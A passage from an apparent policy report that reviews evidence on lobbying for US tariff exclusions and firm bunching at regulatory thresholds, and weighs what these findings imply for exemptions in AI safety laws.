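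They found that lobbying on the tariffs raised the chance of an exclusion by "10% to 16%". These are percentage points, since the regression estimates the probability of approval directly and its coefficients on lobbying run from 0.10 to 0.16. The estimates imply that lobbying raised a company's chance from the average of 13 percent to between 23 and 29 percent. That roughly doubled the chance, though most lobbied requests still failed.

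The effect of lobbying varied widely with company size. Among companies that produce goods, lobbying added about 4 points for small companies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, 40 points for large companies and 45 for very large ones. When service companies are included, the figures for large and very large companies are 39 and 30 points. The evidence that larger companies gained more from lobbying is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much more they gained.

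Lobbying helped very large companies less if they owned a subsidiary in China. Companies with one gained nothing from lobbying in the goods-producing sample and 11 points in the wider one, compared with 50 and 30 points for those without. Eldes and colleagues see this as evidence that officials put American jobs and growth first. They found no sign that large companies won by filing more requests, and filing more lowered each request's chance of success.

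This advantage is surprising given the official criteria. Officials told GAO that they considered whether a company could absorb the tariff, which should have helped small applicants because large companies usually can. However, officials could also count harm to "other U.S. interests", and a large employer can more easily argue that its losses would hurt others too.

Eldes and colleagues also checked whether lobbying worked better for companies that gave to Republicans, and found that it did not. This finding can be compatible with that of Fotak and colleagues, who tested whether donors won more often, because donors could have had an advantage whether or not they lobbied. The samples also differ. Eldes and colleagues class every listed company as very large, so the study by Fotak and colleagues mostly concerns one of the four size groups Eldes and colleagues use.

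The evidence on location is also mixed. *Section 301 and politics* (Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, 2024) reports that approval was 10 percent more likely in counties where the Republican vote share was 10 points higher. Eldes and colleagues compared states and found that companies in states Donald Trump had won comfortably did, if anything, slightly worse. Both results may be right, because a comparison of states can miss differences between counties.

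### Did lobbying cause the approvals?

Companies that lobby may be better run or better connected than others, in which case they would win exclusions more often even if lobbying achieved nothing. Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li tried to rule this out in *Exclusions for Sale?*, which shares its main title with the earlier study of free-trade agreements. Dan Xie's summary of a 2025 seminar describes two tests.

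The first test compares trade lobbying before and after the government announced the tariffs. If lobbying merely identifies powerful companies, the earlier lobbying should predict success as well as the later lobbying does, but only lobbying after the announcement predicted success. The second is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with something that should have no effect, in this case lobbying on subjects other than trade. The relationship between this lobbying and success did not change after the announcement.

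These tests make general political power an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out the possibility that companies began to lobby because the tariffs hurt them badly. Those companies would also have had the strongest case under the official criteria and might have won without a lobbyist.

Chor, Grant and Li also found that requests were more likely to be approved, by between 3.4 and 9.1 percent in Xie's summary, when applicants lobbied, filed through a representative, or received a supportive public comment. The USTR took longer to decide requests with these features and, when it denied them, was less likely to cite insufficient evidence of harm or of dependence on China. Lobbying may have drawn attention to requests, or applicants who lobbied may have documented theirs better.

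### How pooling misleads

A simple comparison of approval rates overstates the effect of lobbying. The table uses figures from Yan, who counts a request as lobbied if the company or another member of its corporate group reported lobbying on the tariffs. The last column is calculated from the others.

| List | Requests | Share with lobbying | Approved, all requests | Approved, with lobbying | Approved, without lobbying |
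|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,813 | 12.6% | 32.8% | 33.1% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 2,869 | 13.4% | 37.4% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 30,283 | 7.5% | 4.9% | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 8,780 | 9.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| All | 52,745 | 9.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 11.9% |

In the bottom row, the USTR approved 22.4 percent of lobbied requests, compared with 12.9 percent of all requests. But approval rates were much higher for all applicants under the first two lists, which accounted for about 36 percent of lobbied requests and 25 percent of the others.

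If lobbying had no effect, each lobbied request would have had only the average chance for its list. The USTR would then have approved about 33 percent of lobbied requests on list 1, 37 percent on list 2, 5 percent on list 3 and 7 percent on list 4, or 15.6 percent of all lobbied requests. So 2.7 of the 9.5 points reflect when companies applied. The rest comes from lists 2, 3 and 4, because lobbied requests on list 1 did no better than others.

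The gap also varies by list, which the pooled figure does not show. On list 2 the gap is 29 points, but that estimate is based on fewer than 400 lobbied requests, and a few companies that filed many requests could account for much of the gap. One corporate group filed 655 requests over the whole period.

Yan's own regression controls for the list, the year, the industry and how easily buyers could replace the product. The estimated advantage for lobbied requests is 5.0 percentage points, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 9.7 points.

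The figures for list 1 conflict with the results of Eldes and colleagues, who found similar benefits from lobbying on every list in nearly all their tests. This is probably because the two studies define a lobbying company differently. Yan looks for lobbying during the same round of tariffs. Eldes and colleagues count any company that lobbied on the tariffs from 2018 to 2020, even if it did so only after the decision. A company that won an exclusion in early 2019 and lobbied in 2020 to extend it would count, although winning led to the lobbying. This could inflate their estimates, especially for the early lists.

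Yan also reports that 89 of 203 lobbying groups won no exclusions, and treats this as a sign that lobbying was a gamble. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of those groups filed four requests or fewer. A group that filed four requests, each with a 22 percent chance of success, would lose all of them 37 percent of the time.

### Steel, aluminium and tariff suspensions

In March 2018 the government also imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, under a different law. Companies applied to the Commerce Department for exclusions, and American producers could object. Fotak and colleagues studied 14,671 of these requests and found no effect of donations, a result they credit to greater transparency and the inspector general's oversight. They found no effect of lobbying either. The official criteria, including whether American producers offered a substitute, explained the decisions.

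The inspector general's reports describe a less orderly process. Rice (2019), in *Management Alert*, warned the Commerce Secretary that a lack of transparency was creating the appearance of improper influence. The Associated Press (2019) reported that officials had discussed requests with interested parties and acted on those conversations, which official records did not mention. KVIA's *Watchdog raises red flags about Trump tariff exemption process* adds that there was an unofficial appeals process and that contact with an objector led the department to change its review criteria. A later audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent*, found that the department had used incomplete and contradictory information to deny requests.

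Data on donations would not capture this kind of influence. Such influence may also have favoured the American producers who objected, but the regression measures applicants' political spending.

A simpler explanation for the missing effect of donations is that the Commerce Department approved 89 percent of the requests in the sample, so most applicants did not need political help. The USTR approved 14.6 percent. With only two processes to compare, economists cannot tell whether oversight or a high approval rate made the difference. Listed companies may also have had an advantage as a group. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *GAO recommends improvements to steel aluminum tariff exclusion process* puts the approval rate for all applicants at two-thirds, though that figure may include requests that the department rejected as incomplete.

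Opponents have more power when Congress grants the tariff relief. A company can ask Congress to suspend the tariff on a product it imports, and Congress combines hundreds of these requests into one bill that passes by unanimous consent, so a single legislator's objection can stop it. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2018) studied more than 1,400 proposed suspensions from 1999 to 2006 and found that suspensions were less likely to pass when other firms opposed them. Eldes and colleagues report that the study also found that lobbying spending by domestic competitors reduced the chances further. Fotak and colleagues list it among studies that found little effect from lobbying, but both groups report that it found an effect from opposition.

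In the China process, opposition was less effective. Eldes and colleagues found that supportive comments helped fairly consistently, while opposing comments were associated with more denials only on lists 2 and 4. According to GAO, only 5 percent of requests on the first two lists and 15 percent on the others attracted any comments. American steel mills have a clear reason to watch for requests to import steel, but many of the Chinese products had no comparable American producer. Objectors who did come forward had no veto.

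### Exchange or information

The donation results are the best evidence for the exchange account, since a donation to Democrats does not make a company's application less informative. The estimated effects were larger for donations to senators, especially those on committees that oversee trade. Companies that hired lobbyists with past or future jobs in the Trump administration also won exclusions more often.

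The main weakness is that donors may differ from other companies in ways the regressions miss. For instance, companies that give to Republicans may be more common in Republican counties. If officials favoured those counties, as Lopatin and colleagues' results suggest, donors would do better even if officials ignored donations. The decisions would still be political, but officials would be rewarding voters instead of donors. Comparing companies within the same state does not rule out this explanation.

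Chor, Grant and Li's findings on review times and reasons for denial support the information account. Yan reads the evidence the same way, noting that the USTR approved fewer requests for products that buyers could easily replace. Swenson (2025), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade War Tariff Exemptions on U.S. Trade*, found that approvals followed the official criteria on alternative suppliers. These findings are good evidence that the economic merits mattered, but they do not establish how lobbying worked. Officials could have followed the criteria in most cases and done favours in close ones. Yan's model assumes that companies lobby to convey information, so it cannot test that assumption.

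Both mechanisms probably operated, but neither decided most cases. Political spending accounts for a net 9 percent of approvals in Fotak and colleagues' sample. Which tariff list a product was on mattered far more. Approval rates fell from over 30 percent on the first two lists to under 7 percent on the last two, and GAO found that most of the drop remained after controlling for product type. USTR officials suggested that they had asked for more information on the later lists, including each company's revenue, which made weak claims of harm easier to spot.

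These results all come from the first Trump administration, and Fotak and colleagues caution that another administration might behave differently. The programme has since shrunk, and by June 2026 exclusions from the China tariffs covered only 178 products, according to Skadden's *A Rare Opportunity* (2026). When the government considered extending exclusions in September 2025, it asked in the Federal Register (2025) whether an extension would be consistent with "the Administration's priorities and U.S. interests". That is vaguer than a question about suppliers and gives officials more room to favour their supporters. But with 178 products, economists would have much less data to detect such favouritism.

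### What carries over to AI law

The AI laws of the European Union and the three American states contain far too few exemptions for a similar study. If lobbying raised the chance of relief from 13 to 18 percent, about the effect that Yan found, a researcher would need roughly 820 lobbied requests and 820 others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance.

Unsuccessful requests for AI exemptions are also harder to find. The USTR published its denials, but no legislature publishes a list of the exemptions that AI companies asked for and did not get, though some appear in lobbying records and early drafts. A study of only the exemptions in the final text would make lobbying seem far more effective than it is, as would a study of the 6,800 successful tariff requests that ignored the 45,900 failures.

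The finding about large companies needs the most care when applied to AI regulation. The USTR could approve a large company's request and deny a small company's request for a similar product. But a legislature that exempts a class of AI developers cannot limit the exemption to those that lobbied well, and a revenue threshold exempts only companies below a certain size. If large AI developers have the same advantage as large importers, it is more likely to show up in how a law defines their duties, or in whether it requires audits at all.

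Tariff exclusions covered every importer of a product, so they invited the same free riding as an exemption for all open-weight models. But they lapsed unless the USTR renewed them, so companies had to make their case again, whereas an exemption in a statute normally lasts until the legislature repeals it.

Tariff suspensions are a better guide than tariff exclusions to how legislators treat opposition, because Congress writes suspensions into a bill, as legislators do with AI exemptions. But opponents' influence over suspensions depends partly on the rule of unanimous consent. AI bills can pass by majority vote, so an opponent of an exemption has to persuade more than one legislator. Opponents of a tariff suspension are also usually competing producers, who organise more easily than the public.

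The closest match to the China process is the European Commission's case-by-case judgement of whether a model above 10^25 FLOP really presents systemic risk. The tariff studies give some reason to expect that well-documented and well-connected applicants would do better there. But so few companies train models of that size that a regression will probably never settle the question. Outsiders would have to examine the decisions one at a time, which is possible only if the Commission publishes its reasons.

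## Calibrated models: whether exclusions change the rule itself

The regressions on tariff exclusions compare companies that applied for relief from a tariff already in place, so they don't show whether the government would have set a lower tariff without exclusions. Economists can't observe what it would have done, so they have to calculate it with a calibrated model.

A calibrated model is a set of equations for how buyers, producers and the government behave. Economists choose the unknown numbers so that the model reproduces known facts, then change one feature and solve the equations again. Suppose a 20 percent tariff reduced imports of a product by 30 percent. An economist could assume that each percentage point of tariff reduces imports by 1.5 percent, and predict that a 10 percent tariff would have reduced them by 15 percent. The model reproduces the 30 percent fall only because the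 economist chose the 1.5 to fit it, so the fit is no evidence that the model is right. The 15 percent prediction depends on imports responding in proportion to the tariff, which the economist assumed.

Models of tariff exclusions also assume that the government sets the tariff that best serves some objective, and that its objective would have been the same under different exclusion rules.

### Why exclusions could raise a tariff

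*Exclusions for Sale*, the study of the China tariffs by Chor, Grant and Li, models three economies: the United States, China and the rest of the world. Each makes its own variety of every good. An American tariff on Chinese varieties moves income from American buyers to American producers and lowers the price Chinese suppliers receive. The model represents the 2016 election as a fall in the weight the American government gives to Chinese producers' profits, which leads the government to prefer a higher tariff.

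The government sets one tariff for each product code in the customs schedule. Each code covers many goods, and American buyers depend on China for some of them much more than for others. Where buyers depend heavily on China, a tariff does less to help American producers or reduce Chinese profits. The government would rather spare those goods but does not know which they are, so it invites companies to apply for exclusions.

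An invented example shows how this affects the tariff. Suppose a tariff of t percent is worth 40t − t² to the government on an ordinary good, and 10t − t² on a dependent good, meaning one that buyers can hardly find outside China. The government prefers a tariff of 20 percent on ordinary goods and 5 percent on dependent ones. If one good in ten is dependent and the government must set a single tariff for all goods, the average value per good is 37t − t², and it chooses 18.5 percent. If it can exclude the dependent good, it raises the tariff on the other nine to 20 percent.

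Chor, Grant and Li calibrated their model separately for each product code, using import shares, the share of goods excluded and the actual tariffs. Exclusions covered $53 billion of imports, or 15.8 percent of targeted imports. In the model, the average tariff is 21.5 percent with exclusions and 20.7 percent without them. The welfare cost, measured against the ordinary tariffs before the trade war, is $14.4 billion with exclusions and $11.9 billion without.

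A country as large as the United States can gain from a modest tariff because foreign suppliers cut their prices to keep selling there. In the model, a government that cared only about this gain would set a tariff of 9.9 percent. Well above that level, each extra percentage point costs more than the one before, so even a small increase can be expensive.

Even so, the rise in the average tariff does not seem to explain the whole $2.5 billion. If American buyers paid the full 0.8 points on the $282 billion of targeted imports that were not excluded, the cost would be only about $2.3 billion, even before subtracting the revenue the government would collect. The increases may be larger than average on heavily imported products. Exclusions may also recover little of the lost welfare, because they cut the tariff to zero, which is almost as far below 9.9 percent as 20.7 percent is above it.

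The harm in this model comes from the government's objective. The government uses exclusions to make a politically attractive tariff work better, which lowers national welfare. A government that wanted only to maximise national welfare could use exclusions to raise it.

The model also assumes that officials fine-tune the tariff with exclusions in mind. In practice they used a few standard rates between 7.5 and 25 percent, with gaps much larger than 0.8 points. They offered exclusions after companies complained, so they may not have expected to grant any when they chose the first rates. The assumption fits later tariffs better. According to American Action Forum's *Tariff Exemptions*, the "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025 came with general exemptions. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down, and the ones that replaced them in 2026 also have exemptions.

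Dani Rodrik found in 1986 that giving a government a better tool can leave the country worse off. He compared an industry that can lobby only for tariffs with one that can lobby only for production subsidies. A subsidy normally does less damage, because it does not raise prices for consumers. But as Rodrik (1994) explains in *What Does the Political Economy Literature on Trade Policy (Not) Tell Us*, a government can give a subsidy to a single firm, whereas a tariff protects every firm in the industry. Free riding therefore holds back lobbying for tariffs much more than lobbying for subsidies. Firms may win so much more in subsidies that the country would be better off with the tariff. Exclusions also let a government treat cases separately, though in Chor, Grant and Li's model the damage comes from the tariff the government prefers, not from extra lobbying.

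### Why lobbying could lower it

Yan modelled the same tariffs and reached a more favourable conclusion about lobbying. In the model, the government sets a tariff for each sector, and each applicant then learns how much an exclusion for its product would serve the government's objective. The applicant can pay a fixed cost to lobby, which gives officials a slightly imprecise estimate of that value. If it does not lobby, officials infer that the value is probably low. Officials approve a request when they expect it to serve their objective, though a random political shock can tip the decision either way. Lobbying is worth its cost only to applicants whose exclusions have a high enough value.

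Yan uses two older sets of tariffs, the ordinary rates and the much higher rates for countries without normal trade relations, to estimate how much weight the government gives to American producers and buyers. Yan chooses the weight on Chinese profits that brings the model's tariffs close to the real ones. The remaining numbers, including the cost of lobbying, are set using lobbying and approval rates. Lobbying costs about $20,000 in a sector where buyers spend $100 million.

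To separate the effect of lobbying on the tariff from its effect on approvals, Yan solved the model for four cases.

| Government expected lobbying | Lobbying took place | Average tariff | Requests approved | Welfare cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20.7% | 7.9% | $2.12bn |
| Yes | No | 20.7% | 5.3% | $2.17bn |
| No | Yes | 24.3% | 7.5% | $2.60bn |
| No | No | 24.3% | 4.8% | $2.59bn |

Lobbying cuts the welfare cost by about 18 percent between the top and bottom rows. Nearly all of the saving comes from the lower tariff. If the government expects lobbying and none occurs, the country still saves about $420 million. The lobbying itself saves only about $50 million more. At the higher tariff, lobbying saves nothing, because companies spend slightly more on it than the better decisions are worth.

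The result therefore depends on why the government sets a lower tariff when it expects lobbying. Yan's explanation is that a higher tariff would lead more companies to pay for lobbyists, and the government takes that waste into account. But lobbying costs only $37 million in the model, and about $50 million at the higher tariff. The $13 million saving looks too small to explain a cut of 3.6 points. Yan's formula for the government's objective also leaves out lobbying costs and includes only producers' income, buyers' profits and tariff revenue. Some other feature of the model may be lowering the tariff, and Yan notes that the tariff need not fall in every sector.

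The model also underestimates how often officials grant relief to companies that do not lobby, predicting that they approve 3.1 percent of these companies' requests when the actual average across sectors was 9.4 percent. It may therefore exaggerate how much officials needed lobbyists to tell them which requests were good.

### How both results can hold

Chor, Grant and Li ask what would have happened without exclusions. Yan keeps exclusions in all four cases and asks what would have happened without lobbying. Both could be right if offering exclusions raises the tariff and lobbying for them then brings it part of the way back down. (The figure of 20.7 percent appears in both studies by coincidence. In *Exclusions for Sale* it is the tariff the government would have chosen without exclusions. In Yan's model it is the estimate of the tariff the government did choose.)

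The models still differ on the effect of information. In Chor, Grant and Li's model, a government that can find out which goods to spare taxes the others more heavily, while in Yan's, a government that expects to learn more from lobbyists chooses a lower tariff. Adding a fifth case to Yan's model, with no exclusions, would show whether the exclusion process as a whole raises or lowers the tariff there.

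The two models' estimates of the cost of the policy the government adopted also differ widely, at $14.4 billion and $2.1 billion. The dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to what exclusions cost. The idea that exclusions can make the general rule harsher has better support, because it assumes only that the government dislikes applying one rate to very different goods. How much harsher is uncertain, and Yan's finding that lobbying softens the rule depends on a mechanism that the paper does not adequately explain.

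### Stricter duties for the developers that remain

The same arithmetic can apply to an AI law. Suppose legislators are choosing how much each developer must spend on safety testing. Given the political pressures they face, they would like to require $20 million from a large developer and $5 million from a small one. If half of the developers are small and the law must treat all of them alike, legislators will settle on $12.5 million. If they can exempt the small developers, they will require $20 million from the large ones. An exemption can therefore lead to a stronger rule for the developers still covered, even where a weaker rule would have passed without it.

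Open-weight models could have a similar effect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous uses and cut off the users responsible, but this is much less practical for a developer whose model anyone can download. Legislators might drop a duty to do this if it had to cover both, but keep it for other developers if they could exempt open-weight ones.

A stricter rule is harmful in the tariff models because the tariff is already above the best level for the country. AI safety duties may well be below that level, since the firms that pay for them are organised and most of the people they protect are not. In that case, stricter duties on the remaining developers are a benefit that legislators have to weigh against the risk from those they exempt. With ten developers in the example, the exemption reduces total spending on testing from $125 million to $100 million but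 concentrates it on the five large ones. That makes the public safer if large developers create nearly all the danger. If a small developer can build an equally dangerous model, more testing by the large ones will not prevent an accident at the small one.

Requiring $20 million from large developers and $5 million from small ones may also be better than fully exempting the small ones. California did something closer to this when it left smaller frontier developers with a few basic duties.

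There is also an argument for allowing no exemptions. Panagariya and Rodrik (1993), in *Political-Economy Arguments for a Uniform Tariff*, consider a rule that every industry must have the same tariff. Any increase one industry wins then applies to all the others, so each has less reason to lobby. A uniform rule may also restrain a future government that wants to favour particular industries. Likewise, an AI developer that lobbied against a uniform audit duty would be paying for relief that its competitors would share. Panagariya and Rodrik do not regard either argument as conclusive. A uniform audit duty that is too costly for small developers would also give all developers a reason to oppose it together.

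The comparison with tariffs fails because a tariff's measurable cost falls mainly on buyers, whereas an AI safety rule is meant to prevent uncertain harm to people who neither build nor buy the AI system. There is no record of how many disasters occur at different levels of testing, so economists lack comparable data to calibrate a model of AI exemptions.

This difference also weakens the case for treating lobbying as useful information. Yan assumes that the companies that gain most from an exclusion are also the ones whose exclusion best serves the government's objective. This is plausible for tariffs, because a company that can buy a part only from China gains a lot from relief, and the government has little reason to tax that part. The paper leaves the exact conditions to a future version. But an AI developer with poor safeguards may gain more from an exemption than a careful one, because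 it would have to spend more to comply. If officials treated that developer's lobbying as a sign that it deserved relief, they would exempt the wrong company.

Yan suggests applying the model to other decisions in which officials rely on companies for information, including export controls and environmental permits. Permits raise the same difficulty as AI because a factory knows what cleaner equipment would cost, but its neighbours suffer the pollution.

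### Evidence that an exemption was necessary

Suppose legislators add an exemption for open-weight developers to an AI bill, and the bill passes. Supporters of the exemption say the bill needed it to pass, while critics say it made the law ineffective. The supporters' claim is credible if an earlier version without the exemption failed, enough legislators to change the result cited open-weight models as their reason for opposing it, and those legislators then voted for the amended bill. The claim is much weaker if the bill already had a majority or if the exemption changed no votes.

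The claim that an exemption made the other duties stricter needs different evidence. Letters or testimony in which negotiators linked the exemption to a stricter duty, such as an audit, would be more convincing than timing. A comparison with a state that had similar politics but no exemption, and ended up with a weaker audit or none, would be too. Timing alone would not be enough, because even if both provisions entered a bill in the same amendment, a serious accident that month could have made the audit popular anyway.

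A researcher would also have to measure how many of the most capable models the exemption covers, which duties their developers escape, and whether those developers do the same safety work voluntarily. Supporters and critics of an exemption can both be right. If a bill could pass only by exempting the developers of nine of the ten most capable models, the exemption was necessary, but the law still does not address most of the danger.

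## Natural experiments with thresholds in trade, employment and finance

A threshold determines which firms a law covers, but it can also change how firms behave. A company slightly above the threshold can escape a duty by shrinking, or appearing to shrink. Economists have studied this in older laws on trade, employment and finance by comparing firms on either side of a threshold, or firms before and after a government moves it. These comparisons are called natural experiments because nobody arranged the events for research.

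### How bunching works

When a duty starts at a threshold, more cases than expected fall just below it and fewer fall just above. Economists call this bunching, and they use the size of the excess to measure how strongly firms respond.

Suppose an audit rule costs $1 million a year and applies to companies with at least $50 million in revenue, and every company keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit. A company that would have $54 million in revenue without the rule makes $5.4 million before the audit and $4.4 million after it. If it holds its revenue just under $50 million, it avoids the audit and makes almost $5 million. A company that would have $60 million in revenue makes about $5 million either way, and any larger company does better by growing and paying for the audit.

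If there would normally be 100 companies with revenue of $40 million to $50 million and another 100 with $50 million to $60 million, the rule would leave 200 in the first group and none in the second. In practice, some companies cannot control their revenue so closely, and others don't know about the rule. If the economist found 140 and 60, she would conclude that 40 percent of the companies with a reason to hold back did so.

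It is hard to know that each group would have had 100 companies without the rule. Researchers estimate this from an earlier period, another country, or the pattern among companies far from the threshold. Even if the estimate is good, researchers cannot tell from it whether companies really stayed small or only reported smaller numbers.

### Parcels worth just under $800

Until 2025, a person in the United States could import up to $800 of goods a day without paying tariffs or most customs fees. In March 2016, Congress raised this "de minimis" limit from $200 through a little-noticed provision of a large customs bill, according to ProPublica's *How Trump Tariffs Are Creating Jobs for Canadians*.

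Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2024), in *The Value of De Minimis Imports*, used shipping records from three parcel carriers to count parcels in $10 bands of declared value before and after the American limit rose from $200 to $800. They also counted parcels that passed through the United States on their way to other rich countries, since the limit did not apply to them. Compared with those parcels, shipments to American addresses stopped bunching below $200 and began to bunch below $800. There were 24 percent fewer parcels $100 above the new limit than $100 below it.

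The drop was 63 percent for parcels from China. Chinese goods faced an average tariff of about 15 percent, and goods from elsewhere about 2 percent. Including customs costs of about $23 per parcel, an $810 parcel would have incurred about $147 in charges if it came from China and about $40 if it came from elsewhere. The higher charges probably explain the stronger response.

The law prohibited sellers from splitting an order to stay below the limit, and the pattern was much the same for single-item parcels, which cannot be split. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal conclude that many sellers cut their prices. False declarations would produce the same pattern, although customs audits and carriers' insurance rules discouraged them. If sellers did cut prices, American buyers gained from the avoidance, whereas a developer's avoidance of a safety test would have no such benefit.

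Bunching was only a small part of the exemption's effect. Imports under it grew from $9.2 billion in 2016 to $54.5 billion in 2023, as online retailers such as Shein and Temu built their businesses on shipping directly to customers. The average parcel in 2024 was worth $54, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade. With that average, at most 27 percent of parcels could have been worth $200 or more, so most would have been exempt under the old limit too. The rise to $800 therefore cannot explain most of the growth in parcel numbers. Online shopping and the new tariffs on Chinese goods, which made the exemption more valuable, probably mattered more.

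Online retailers, parcel carriers and shoppers benefited from the exemption. Domestic retailers that imported the same goods in bulk had to pay the tariff, and members of Congress introduced five bills to narrow the exemption. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that abolishing it would cost the country $10.9 billion to $13.0 billion a year. The average tariff on direct purchases would rise from 0.5 to 11.8 percent in the poorest postal areas, and from 1.5 to 6.5 percent in the richest. For small transactions, paperwork can cost more than the duty. In Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's simplest calculation, abolishing the exemption raises the price of exempt goods by 24 percent, and 17 of those 24 points come from customs fees rather than tariffs.

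President Trump suspended the exemption in 2025 under an emergency-powers law. The Court of International Trade upheld the suspension in August 2026 (BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules*, 2026), although the Supreme Court had ruled that the same law could not authorise tariffs on its own (Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*). The trade court reasoned that the president had withdrawn a privilege, not created a new tariff. Congress has also voted to abolish the exemption permanently from 2027, according to 卜's Chinese news report on the trade court's ruling, *美法院裁定特朗普有权对800美元以下商品征税，去年已征逾10亿美元*.

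The loss to shoppers is about $34 a person in the simplest estimate, which is too little for most people to organise over. The outcome fits the theory that unorganised groups lose, but hostility to Chinese imports may explain it equally well. The case also shows that an exemption written into a statute can end before the legislature's repeal takes effect.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many employment duties begin when a firm has 50 workers. It must create a works council (a body that represents employees), set up a health and safety committee, and report detailed information about its staff to the government. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

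In France, the number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees. The United States, which did not have these rules, has no similar drop. Garicano and colleagues also examined firms further from the threshold. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms declines steadily as size increases. In France this pattern breaks around 50 employees and then resumes at a lower level. The lower level suggests that firms well above the threshold are smaller than they would otherwise be, because the duties make every worker more expensive.

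They estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. For a firm with 50 workers, that is a little more than one worker's pay. A cost this small can still produce a visible bulge, because a firm that would ideally employ 52 people gives up little profit by stopping at 49. The last few workers it would hire would add only slightly more to its income than they cost.

The estimated loss is 3.4 percent of GDP. Much of it comes from an assumption that French wages cannot fall freely, so higher labour costs cause unemployment. If wages could adjust fully, the loss would be 1.3 percent. In the model, small firms gain because they remain exempt while wages fall, and workers and large firms lose. The model treats the duties purely as a tax, so these figures leave out any benefit to workers from a safety committee or works council.

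An exemption can therefore help small firms at the expense of others even if no firm changes size to qualify. In AI, a small developer might hire safety researchers or rent chips more cheaply because compliance costs leave its larger competitors with less to spend on them. But compliance is probably too small a share of AI spending for this effect to matter much.

### Companies that kept their shares below $75 million

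The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies listed on American stock markets to test their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor report on them. Much of the cost was fixed, so it was greatest relative to size for small companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these requirements for most companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, executives and other insiders.

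Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies stayed below the threshold to keep the exemption. These companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and disclosed more bad news.

The definition of public float explains these choices. Suppose outsiders own 8 million of a company's shares at $10 each, for a float of $80 million. If insiders buy 700,000 of those shares, the float falls to $73 million and the company avoids the audit, although nothing about its business has changed. Bad news can have the same effect if it lowers the share price to $9. Investing less is more damaging, because the company gives up projects that might have been profitable.

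A struggling company might also invest less and report bad news, so those two findings alone would be weak evidence of avoidance. The payouts are stronger evidence, because a company in trouble usually tries to keep its cash.

The exemption began as a delay. BIO's *Sarbanes Oxley 404(b) recommendations made by the 2009 Government-Business Forum* (2016), from the biotechnology industry's trade association, recounts that a 2009 forum on small companies recommended making the exemption permanent and raising a related SEC threshold from $75 million to $250 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) reports that in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below $75 million from the outside audit of their controls. Each postponement gave companies more time to argue that they could manage without the audit, without giving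 up anything they had already paid for. AI laws with deferred start dates give companies the same opportunity.

### The bank that outgrew its threshold

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These covered capital, stress tests and liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Mid-sized banks wanted a higher threshold. In 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee to raise it. His bank had about $40 billion in assets at the time and would soon reach $50 billion.

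In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in assets but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. The Fed sorted large banks into four categories in 2019, and some of its changes relaxed the rules more than the law required (bankregblog, *The Upcoming Congressional Hearings on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*).

Silicon Valley Bank grew to more than $200 billion in assets, so the Fed could have applied the full standards to it. Under the 2019 categories, however, the bank did not have to meet the main liquidity requirement for large banks, and it had not yet undergone a Fed stress test when it collapsed in March 2023. The collapse was then the second-largest bank failure in American history.

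The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own conduct and blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, for failing to control the bank's risks. It also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not acted firmly enough on the problems they found. The looser rules were another cause, according to Axios' *Fed will consider tougher banking rules after SVB failure* (2023).

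That last finding is the most disputed. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, was judging rules that the Fed had adopted under his predecessor, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent Bank Failure Reports Point to Increased Scrutiny of US Banks* notes. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that one board member had controlled the review, and she called for an independent one. The findings about supervisors also leave it unclear whether stricter rules would have helped. If supervisors failed to use the powers they had, stricter rules might have made no difference, but clear requirements might have forced the bank to act without waiting for a supervisor to insist.

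One failure cannot show which cause mattered most, and other banks of similar size survived under the same rules. The case is still a useful contrast to the other three, because Silicon Valley Bank did not have to stay small to avoid stricter rules after Congress and the Fed raised the threshold. An economist looking only for banks bunching just below the threshold would have missed that change.

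### What makes a threshold distort behaviour

Bunching depends heavily on how easily the measured quantity can be adjusted. A seller can change a price in minutes, and insiders can buy shares in a day. A firm can stop hiring at 49 people, but a firm of 200 cannot easily shrink to that size. Firms already close to a threshold can easily adjust almost any quantity, so bunching usually affects a narrow band of firms.

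A larger jump in duties widens that band. In the audit example, a $1 million duty affects companies with up to $10 million more revenue than the threshold, and a $3 million duty would affect those with up to $30 million more. Legislators can reduce the incentive by phasing duties in. If the $3 million duty took effect in three equal steps, at revenues of $50 million, $100 million and $150 million, a company would save at most $1 million by staying below any one step.

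A threshold that is never updated may gradually cover the wrong firms, even if none of them tries to avoid it. But raising it moves the incentive to bunch to the new threshold, as happened with parcels, and exempts everyone between the old threshold and the new one. The bank case shows why an update needs its own justification, since the new threshold of $250 billion was five times the old one, far more than an adjustment for inflation.

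### Training compute

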